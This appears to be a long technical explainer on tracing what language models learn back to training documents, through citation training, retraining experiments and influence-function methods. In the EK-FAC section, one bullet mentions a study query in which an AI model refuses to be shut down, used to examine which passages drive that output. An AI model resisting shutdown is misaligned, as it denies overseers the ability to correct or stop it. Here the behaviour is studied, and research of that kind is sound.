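The project labels a question unsupported when it finds no supporting document among the 100 that BM25 ranked highest. This doesn't establish that the answer is absent from the training text, as the project describes it. For example, one unsupported question asks who sang "I ran all the way home", and the expected answer is "The Impalas". A page that mentions "the 1959 Impalas hit" would fail the string match because "1959" comes between the two words. A page ranked 101st would not be checked, and Qwen could wrongly reject a supporting page.

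Gu and colleagues offer the low accuracy on unsupported questions as evidence that the labels are right. For a rough estimate of how many are wrong, suppose that some questions labeled unsupported do have supporting documents, and that the model answers those correctly as often as it does supported questions. The 0.8% accuracy on unsupported questions in Natural Questions would then mean that at most 0.8 / 19.6, or about 4%, are mislabeled. The same calculation for SQuAD gives 13%. The true shares could be higher, because an answer that the search missed is probably rare in the training text, and nanochat does worse on rare answers.

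The check also isn't independent of the labels, because both depend on the same answer string. If the expected answer has an unusual form, a search is less likely to find it in the documents, and the model is less likely to produce it word for word. The question could then be labeled unsupported and the model's answer marked wrong, even if the fact was in the training text and the model had learned it. The "supported" label is safer, since there is always a document to inspect.

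### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Ordinary pretraining text carries no information about its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, argues that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. If each document carried a name during training, a model might learn to give that name when it states a fact from that document.

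Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with invented biographies. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four made-up people, and gave each document an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". No fact appeared in more than one document. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents. They then used half of the documents to train it to give an identifier with each answer to a question, and tested it on the other half.

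Where Khalifa and colleagues put the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model usually cited the wrong source. They think it had learned to connect the identifier with the document as a whole rather than with individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. The repetition added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A less demanding alternative put the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

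These documents were unusually simple, with one short sentence per fact. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of newly written fictional documents, and used titles as identifiers. The fictional documents are the best test, since the model could not have seen them before. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

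| Training on the fictional documents | Answers correct | Citations correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| Title after each passage | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Generated questions and answers | 31.9% | 24.4% |

Repeating the identifier had worked for the biographies but did almost nothing here. A method called active indexing did help. It uses other language models to write new training examples from the documents. Some examples name a document and ask about its contents. Others ask a question that draws on several documents and give an answer with the titles attached. Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original 392 million.

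A model can memorize which title follows which text without being able to use that connection when it answers a question, which helps to explain the difference. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested a model that had processed the fictional documents and their titles many times. It named the right title 74.6% of the time when given a complete document, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

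The model must have learned some real connections between facts and titles, because guessing titles from the subject of a question can't account for its results either. To test this, the researchers ranked all the titles by how similar they were in meaning to each question and answer. Even in the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average, about 40% of the citations were correct.

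### Descriptions of the source

A label can also describe the kind of source a text comes from without naming the document. In *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026), a small language model tags each training document with its source, its type of content and how long the information is likely to stay valid. A textbook page might get "Academic; Reference; Evergreen". The tag T goes in front of the document, and training minimizes

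L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, T),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the document and leaves out those of the tag. The model therefore learns to predict text from a description of its source. Nothing in this training teaches it to do the reverse and name the source of a text, so KoCo is a way to steer a model and not a way to trace facts.

The steering has some effect. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 36.6% without a tag, 34.8% with a tag for an opinion post on X, and 40.4% with a tag for an official FAQ. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having learned which sources are reliable. But the FAQ tag might help partly because TruthfulQA also consists of questions and answers.

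The tags are uncertain. The tagger agreed with larger commercial models on 75.5% to 82.6% of labels, depending on the category. The source label added very little to general performance. The average over ten benchmarks was 53.48 with all three labels and 53.43 without the source label.

Other results suggest that specific labels are more useful than broad ones. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model given web addresses or detailed quality scores needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping addresses and locations on questions where the right answer depends on the country. Most of that benefit probably came from the address, since it can reveal both the country and the publisher.

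### Is a learned citation the true origin?

A model that cites its training documents produces the title in the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting tokens. Huang and colleagues restrict it to titles that exist, so it can't invent a document, but it can still choose the wrong one. On the fictional documents, about three citations in four did not match the reference. (A few of these may point to another document that also supports the answer.)

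A citation can name a document that supports the answer even if the model didn't learn the answer from it. The model with no training on the fictional documents still got 24.2% of the answers right, presumably by guessing or giving generic answers. Active indexing raised this to 31.9%, so many of the correct answers may not have depended on the documents. If the model guesses an answer and then gives the right title, the citation is still useful to a reader, but it misrepresents how the model got the answer.

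Facts that the model had already learned raise the same problem. Suppose a model learned about the Space Needle from travel sites during pretraining, and further training on Wikipedia then taught it to cite the article "Space Needle". The article supports the answer, but the model had learned the fact before it processed that copy of the article. With active indexing, the model may also learn a fact from one of the generated questions and answers. The citation would then name the document that another model used to write the example, not the text from which the model learned the fact.

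Research on retrieved documents makes a similar distinction. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the source to construct the answer. A model can recall an answer from training and attach a retrieved page that happens to agree. *Cited but Unused* (2026) connects this behaviour to wider research on explanations that models produce after the fact.

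When a model reports that its answer came from a document in the prompt, though, it can draw on traces of the processing that led to the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studied models that answered a question with a document in the prompt and then had to say where the answer came from. Altering internal values stored while the model processed the question and answer could change its report. A model citing a training document has only associations from training to draw on, and the training methods above reward it for giving the expected title whether or not that document taught it the fact.

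The biographies used by Khalifa and colleagues avoid most of these problems because the people were invented and each fact had a single source, so a correct identifier names the document that contained the fact. For real text, it is safer to treat a learned citation as a suggestion of where to look for support.

### Exposure is not yet learning

Entity and answer labels are more trustworthy than a model's own citations because they describe the training text directly. They establish exposure, meaning that the model processed a passage that mentions these entities or answers this question. The nanochat model had been exposed to the answer to every supported question and still got most of them wrong. However, *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is missing.

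When the model does answer correctly, the labels still can't show which passage was responsible. If one of the Wikipedia models got the Space Needle question wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next, and the labels showed three passages about the tower and the fair between those checkpoints, other passages could still explain the change. Gottesman and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the model processed roughly 96,000 chunks in that time. Some of them may have been about Seattle or other world's fairs, and earlier passages may already have brought the model close to the right answer. To find out whether the three passages mattered, someone would have to train the model again without them.

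## What happens when the suspected source is removed and the model is retrained?

The most direct way to find out whether a document taught a model a fact is to retrain the model without that document. If everything else stays the same and the new model doesn't know the fact, the document was a cause.

Let f(D) be a model's score on a fact after training on a collection of documents D. The score might be the probability of "1962" after a prompt about the Space Needle. The leave-one-out effect of a document d is

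f(D) − f(D without d),

and the effect of a group of documents S is

f(D) − f(D without S).

Suppose that two web pages, A and B, both state the Space Needle fact, and that either one is enough to teach it. The scores might be:

| Training text | Probability of "1962" |
|---|---|
| Both pages | 0.90 |
| Without page A | 0.90 |
| Without page B | 0.90 |
| Without either page | 0.05 |

Each page has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both has an effect of 0.85. Anyone who tested the pages one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

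The opposite can happen too. Suppose page A states only that the tower was built for the Century 21 Exposition, and page B states only that this exposition was the 1962 World's Fair. If the model needs both pages to learn that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair, it won't learn this when either page is removed. Removing page A, page B or both then has the same effect, 0.85.

One way to share the credit is to use the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what each page contributes over every possible order of adding the pages. In both examples each page gets 0.425. For the hundred local history sites described earlier, an exact calculation could require training 2¹⁰⁰ models, one for each combination of sites.

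### From counting to retraining

Most of the early evidence was correlational. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. (Gu and colleagues and Gottesman and colleagues later found similar patterns in other models.)

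Rare facts could be harder than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues argue against this, noting that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

The retraining test is better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They grouped trivia questions by how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and sampled 100 questions from each group. They then deleted all the matching documents for the sampled questions and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many matching documents and changed little on questions with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway.

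The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on the affected questions, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those too. A test on unaffected questions would have helped separate this general weakness from the effect of losing relevant documents. The deletions were also imprecise. In a check of 300 matching documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

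Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causes without retraining at all. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. One hypothesis was that these models choose whichever answer most often appears in a sentence with the subject, regardless of the question. If Barack Obama appears most often with Chicago, for example, the model might give Chicago as his birthplace. The estimate uses the formula

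P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z. Here X is whether an answer is the subject's most frequent companion, Y is whether the model chooses it, and do(X) means setting X by intervention. Z is anything that could affect both, in this case the number of sentences the pair shares, grouped into five bands. The formula compares pairs within each band and then averages over the bands.

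An answer's chance of being chosen rose by an estimated 18.5 percentage points in the smaller BERT model and 19.8 in the larger one when it was the most frequent companion. Having the exact statement in the training text raised it by only 3.0 and 4.1 points. These estimates are correct only if the analysis accounts for everything that affects both the training-text feature being measured and the model's choice of answer. Elazar and colleagues call this a strong, untestable assumption, which is the main reason to prefer retraining.

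### Swapping documents between checkpoints

Retraining gets much cheaper if it covers only a short stretch of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two OLMo 2 models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Find facts that the model got right for the first time at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards.
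2. Search the text it processed just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones of the same length from the next stretch of training.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint, train on the altered text and test the facts again.

The facts covered 12 relations, such as capitals and owners, and the model had to rank a list of possible answers. In a more drastic version, the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity. They ran each version five times.

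| Model and training steps | Documents replaced: both entities | Documents replaced: either entity | Tokens replaced: either entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Removing co-occurrences lowered accuracy in all four tests, though the models still scored 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so replacing pages had not made the models worse in general. Replacing a page about Paris and France with a page about another capital had about the same effect as replacing it with an unrelated page, so the specific pair mattered.

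Removing every document that mentioned either entity completely stopped the model from learning the fact. Learning it therefore depended on something in those documents, but they made up between a quarter and a half of the text. A model that goes 500 steps without the word "France" might fail to learn the capital because it was trained on too little text about France in general, rather than because statements about the capital were removed.

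Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, moving documents with co-occurrences from the next stretch of training into the current one. Accuracy on the facts those documents mention rose in every test but never reached 100%, even though the original models had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

### Removing documents chosen by a search

Many exam questions aren't about a pair of named entities. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents with BM25 and with Dense Passage Retriever, an embedding search, and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, on questions that the original model had just learned to answer:

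| Model and questions | Unaltered text | BM25 documents replaced | Embedding documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The baseline is 25% to 28%, so the models kept much of what they had learned. Replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference in early trials.

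BM25 had the larger effect in every row. It may be better at finding the documents that matter, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged its results more relevant than those of the embedding search. But the documents it chose contained 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text, which could explain some of the difference. GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to give the answer, depending on the method and the questions.

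### Facts that cross from English to Persian

Whereas Nadkarni and colleagues removed whole documents from only a few hundred training steps, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed single sentences from an entire Persian training collection. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned a fact in English could use it in Persian. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, then tested it on 500 facts with five possible answers each.

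The "hard" choices below are close to the right answer. If the question asks for a country's capital, they include its other large cities and the capitals of its neighbours. The "random" choices are answers to other questions of the same type.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian, hard choices | Accuracy in Persian, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Everything | 46.6% | 61.6% |
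| No sentences with both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing co-occurrences was again not enough to erase the gain from Persian training. With hard choices, that training had added 20.6 points. Removing co-occurrences took away only 6.6 of them, while removing every sentence containing the subject took away 14.2. The last row shows a control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Deleting a similar amount of text at random did no harm, so the loss came from what the removed sentences contained.

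Knowledge from English could explain why so much survived the removal of co-occurrences. To check, Oji and colleagues looked at the facts the model got wrong in English. It still got 30.1% of these right in Persian after they removed co-occurrences, compared with 24.4% after they removed every sentence with the subject. They suspect that the model connects neighbouring sentences, for example when one names Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton. This is plausible, but each percentage is based on only about 240 facts, so the gap could be due to chance.

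The neutral sentences test whether a model fails just because a name is unfamiliar. They mention the subject without revealing the fact, and adding them did not restore accuracy. When Oji and colleagues worded the prompts as questions, however, the neutral sentences raised accuracy by 2.9 points with hard choices. In both cases, familiarity with the name accounts for little of the lost accuracy.

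### What else could carry the fact?

When a fact survives the removal of its obvious sources, there are several places it could have come from.

The OLMo 2 models had already trained for at least 1,000 steps before the altered stretch began, so they may have been close to learning some of the facts from earlier text. Almost any related text would then have been enough for them to finish learning those facts. This is the same situation as in the example of pages A and B, with one page in an earlier batch.

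**Text that the search missed.** Nadkarni and colleagues matched names exactly, so a page about "Seattle's famous tower" would have stayed in.

**Chains of related facts.** One document may connect the Space Needle to the Century 21 Exposition, and another may connect the exposition to 1962. Neither contains the pair the researchers are looking for, the Space Needle and 1962.

**Other languages.** Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject from the training data. After training, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of the facts it didn't know in English. The gap was much smaller before any Persian training (27.5% against 24.1%), so it isn't only because some facts are easier. The model carried some of its English knowledge over to Persian, but not most of it.

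A model can sometimes guess a fact it hasn't learned, for example by inferring an Iranian birthplace from a Persian name. Among the facts about Persian subjects that the model knew in English, it got 55.2% right in Persian when the wrong options were random, but only 25.0% when they were hard to rule out, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. A removal experiment with easy options would count many of these guesses as knowledge that survived.

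These alternatives may also help explain why filtering out sentences about facts the models could have learned lowered accuracy by only 3.2 to 3.7 points in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). At the other extreme, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text with most names replaced by placeholders. About 10% to 13% of the names remained, but models of every size answered factual questions at close to chance. Removing nearly every possible source removes the knowledge but doesn't show which source mattered.

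### Planting facts instead of removing them

Invented facts avoid most of these problems because the model can learn them only from the planted text. Chang and colleagues inserted passages about a government of Mars into OLMo's pretraining data, so they could measure what each exposure added without tracking down every other source.

The test sentences were exact copies from the passage, paraphrases, or sentences that combined information from different parts of it. A single exposure to the passage helped most with the copies and least with the combinations. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but models that had already trained on more text did not learn new facts any better. The first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain.

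To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓₘₐₓ − ℓ₀).

Here ℓ₀ is the log probability of the right phrase before the first exposure, ℓₘₐₓ is the peak after the last one, and ℓ(t) is the value t steps later. If the log probability rises from −6 to −4 and then falls back to −5, half of the gain remains. R fell roughly in line with the logarithm of t, so the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting was also faster with smaller batches.

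If exposures to a fact are too far apart, the model loses what it gained from one before it sees the next. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curve, so its exact value is uncertain. The idea would explain why Kandpal and colleagues saw little change when they removed the documents for rare facts, since the model would never have learned those facts. It also means that a document's timing matters, because a page that raised the probability of "1962" early in training may have no effect on the finished model.

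Planting facts also has weaknesses. The first exposure to a fact has the largest effect, so an experiment with new facts probably overstates the effect of adding one more page about the Space Needle. Redundancy also returns if many planted documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and stated each fact in one to 50 differently worded documents. They know which group of documents taught the model each fact, but if 50 documents state it, removing any one may change nothing. A benchmark like this is therefore better for testing whether a method finds supporting documents than for measuring each document's effect.

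### Noise and cost

Two training runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order can still produce different models. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to the way training is split across graphics processors. On exam questions that the original models had answered correctly, models retrained on unaltered text had an average accuracy of only 78% to 90%. On questions that the original models had all got wrong at the same point, the retrained models got 12% to 21% right.

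If OLMo lost the Space Needle fact after one retraining without three suspect passages, it might well have lost it anyway. The solution is to repeat both versions and compare the averages, but small effects take a lot of repetition. Suppose the probability of "1962" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that removing a page lowers it by half a point. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the number of runs of each version would have to be

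n = 8 × 2² / 0.5² = 128.

All of the removal experiments above took out documents in groups, because this produces larger effects and needs fewer runs. However, nobody can then tell which documents in a group were responsible for the effect.

Rerunning a few hundred steps saves much computation, but it requires checkpoints, the exact order of the training text and the internal state of the training algorithm, which few developers release. It also measures only the effect within those steps. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether documents mattered when the model first learned a fact, early in pretraining. Without those documents, the model might still have learned the fact later from other text. Measuring the leave-one-out effect on a finished model for each of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would require training 3.2 billion models, not counting repeat runs. Most attribution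 methods therefore try to use an existing model to estimate the effect of removing a document.

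## How do influence methods estimate a document's effect without retraining?

Influence methods estimate how a trained model's answers would change if one training document had been given less weight in training. Most of them derive from the influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics for measuring how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

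### The influence function

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N documents,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(dᵢ, θ).

The derivation has three steps:

1. Reweight one document. Add ε · L(d, θ) to the average. Setting ε to −1/N cancels the document's own share, which is the same as removing it.
2. See how the best parameters move. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(d, θ(ε)) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(d, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(d, θ*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
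3. Carry the movement to the query, which is a prompt together with its answer. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss, with ε = −1/N, gives

L(q) without d − L(q) ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

The result is positive if removing the document would raise the query's loss, meaning the document helped. The sign convention varies between papers. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign because it describes giving a document more weight. The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

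The method is easiest to check on a model with one parameter, such as a single number fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9 with a loss of half the squared error. The best fit is the average, 5, and removing the 9 moves it to 3. In the formula, the gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by the number of data points gives a predicted move of −4/3, from 5 to 3.67.

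If a query's correct value is 8, its loss is ½(5 − 8)² = 4.5 before the removal and ½(3 − 8)² = 12.5 after it, a rise of 8. The formula multiplies the query's gradient, −3, by the predicted move, −4/3, and gives a rise of only 4.

The estimate is 4 too low, and half of that error occurs because the predicted move is too short. The Hessian includes the curvature from all three data points, but only two remain after the removal, so the true move is −4/2. Using that move would raise the estimate to 6. The other half occurs because the formula treats the query's loss as linear, but the loss gets steeper as the parameter moves away from 8.

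Both errors shrink as the data grows. With 1,000 numbers that average 5, removing a 9 raises the query's loss by 0.01202, and the estimate is 0.01200. For one web page among hundreds of millions, the error hardly matters. It can matter again when a large group is removed, because the method estimates the group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members. A sum can't account for two pages that back each other up, like pages A and B in the earlier example.

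### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, although both hold for the average of three numbers.

Suppose the model above had two parameters, a and b, and predicted a + b. Any pair that adds up to 5 would fit equally well, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount would not change the loss. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and the Hessian H has no inverse. Large networks have many such directions. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. H can then have negative curvature in some directions, which would reverse the sign of the predicted parameter change there.

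The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and to add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The formula then uses (G + λI)⁻¹. Damping makes the predicted moves smaller. In the one-parameter example, λ = 1 would cut the move from −1.33 to −0.67. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that λ is hard to choose without a known right answer, and that too small a value can make the estimates much worse.

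Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested whether the repaired formula still predicts the effect of retraining. They removed single training examples from small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three alternatives. The table shows the correlations for four of the networks:

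| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments used about 20 deletions per network, so the correlations in the first two columns are very uncertain. The contrast with the last column is too large to be an accident, though. PBRF stands for proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimize

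(1/N) Σ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(d, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the parameters at the end of training and h is the network's output. The first term penalizes changes to the predictions on the training data. (D is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared change in the prediction.) The second term rewards a higher loss on document d, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In other words, if the finished model had to get worse at this one document while changing as little else as possible, what would happen to the query?

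Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The three largest arise because influence methods estimate something other than the result of retraining, which starts from random parameters, has no damping to keep it close to the old model, and may train the model further than before. Only the two smaller parts are approximation errors. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation to the original formula.

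Bae and colleagues argue that this change in the question often doesn't matter, because the PBRF can still identify mislabelled or unusually influential examples. They add that when the original model stopped training early, much of the difference after retraining may come from the extra training rather than the missing example. Retraining is also noisy, as described earlier, which makes it an imperfect standard for comparison.

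These replies are convincing for someone cleaning a dataset, but less so for fact tracing, where the goal is to learn how a model came to know something. A page that taught OLMo about the Space Needle early in training may have almost no gradient by the end, because the model now predicts the page's text with confidence, so the formula would rank it low. The survey by Deng and colleagues lists this among the known objections. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of documents, but it too uses the PBRF rather than retraining as its standard.

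### Why the full formula is out of reach

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 64 quintillion entries, or 256 exabytes at four bytes each. The work of inverting a matrix also grows with the cube of its number of rows.

The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient, not H⁻¹ itself. This product can be calculated once per query and then multiplied by each document's gradient. An older algorithm called LiSSA approximates the product through repeated small corrections. It can take thousands of corrections, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the process has to start again for every query.

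The documents' gradients also take a lot of compute. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that calculating a gradient for every document takes as much compute as pretraining, and that a simple implementation would repeat this for each query. Practical methods therefore have to simplify the curvature, the gradients or both.

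### Comparing gradients directly

The method that needs the least computation, called gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A document scores highly if a training step on it would also lower the query's loss.

Gradient similarity ignores how firmly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (10, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.1 and 1, which reverses the order, because removing A would hardly move a parameter that so many other documents hold in place.

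Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. Imagine measuring the query's loss before and after every training step, with one document per step. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 over the whole run, the changes must add up to 2.2, and each document's influence is its share of that total. Since nobody knows the queries in advance, TracIn estimates the shares afterwards from saved checkpoints:

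TracIn(d, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(d, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ),

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

TracIn doesn't require the training loss to have a unique minimum or the model to have converged. If a hundred local history sites state the Space Needle fact, TracIn splits the credit among them, whereas leave-one-out retraining gives each site zero.

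TracIn ignores what happened between checkpoints and assumes a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the scores computed at every training step better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. The method therefore works less well for anyone who has only the final parameters of an open-weight model. TracIn also doesn't follow a document's effect through later training, so it still credits a page that taught the model a fact even if the model soon forgot the fact and learned it again from another page.

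### EK-FAC and the 2023 study of large models

Grosse and colleagues kept the curvature but simplified it. Their method, EK-FAC, builds on K-FAC, an older approximation that ignores interactions between the network's layers.

Within a layer, K-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for one token is the product of two shorter vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient s at its outputs. The curvature then depends on the average of a product, and K-FAC replaces this with a product of averages:

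G ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole of the second. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the result. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total. This approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent, which is not quite true.

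EK-FAC corrects part of this error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. The correction takes another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their tests because they saw no clear benefit.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's estimates agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did and better than gradient similarity's. The documents that gradient similarity ranked highest had no obvious connection to the query. The comparison with the PBRF shows that EK-FAC approximates it well, but Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

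They compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass over the documents, which reduced the computation needed for the documents' gradients. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, a small fraction of the pretraining data. They also tried a keyword filter similar to BM25 that kept 10,000 passages per query, but it missed influential passages that shared few words with the query.

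The study covered four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. These were some of its findings:

- Influence was concentrated but not in a handful of passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.
- No passage came close to explaining an answer alone. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of the passage multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7, and none of the eight queries examined in detail had a passage that high.
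- Larger models drew on more abstract similarities. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal. For the largest, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal wants its crew to stay.
- Word order mattered. Passages had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer.

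The last result matters for fact tracing because a page can state a fact and still have little influence on a prompt about it. For example, a page with the sentence "The 1962 World's Fair gave Seattle the Space Needle" might have little influence when the prompt begins with the Space Needle and the model has to name the fair. The second result suggests that the model learned its answers from many documents together, although Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the data they didn't search probably contains passages with even more influence.

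### Random projection and TRAK

Shortening the gradients also reduces the computation. Random projection replaces a gradient of billions of numbers with a few thousand random combinations of them. With enough combinations, the dot products between gradients stay roughly the same, and a researcher can calculate each document's short gradient once and reuse it for every query.

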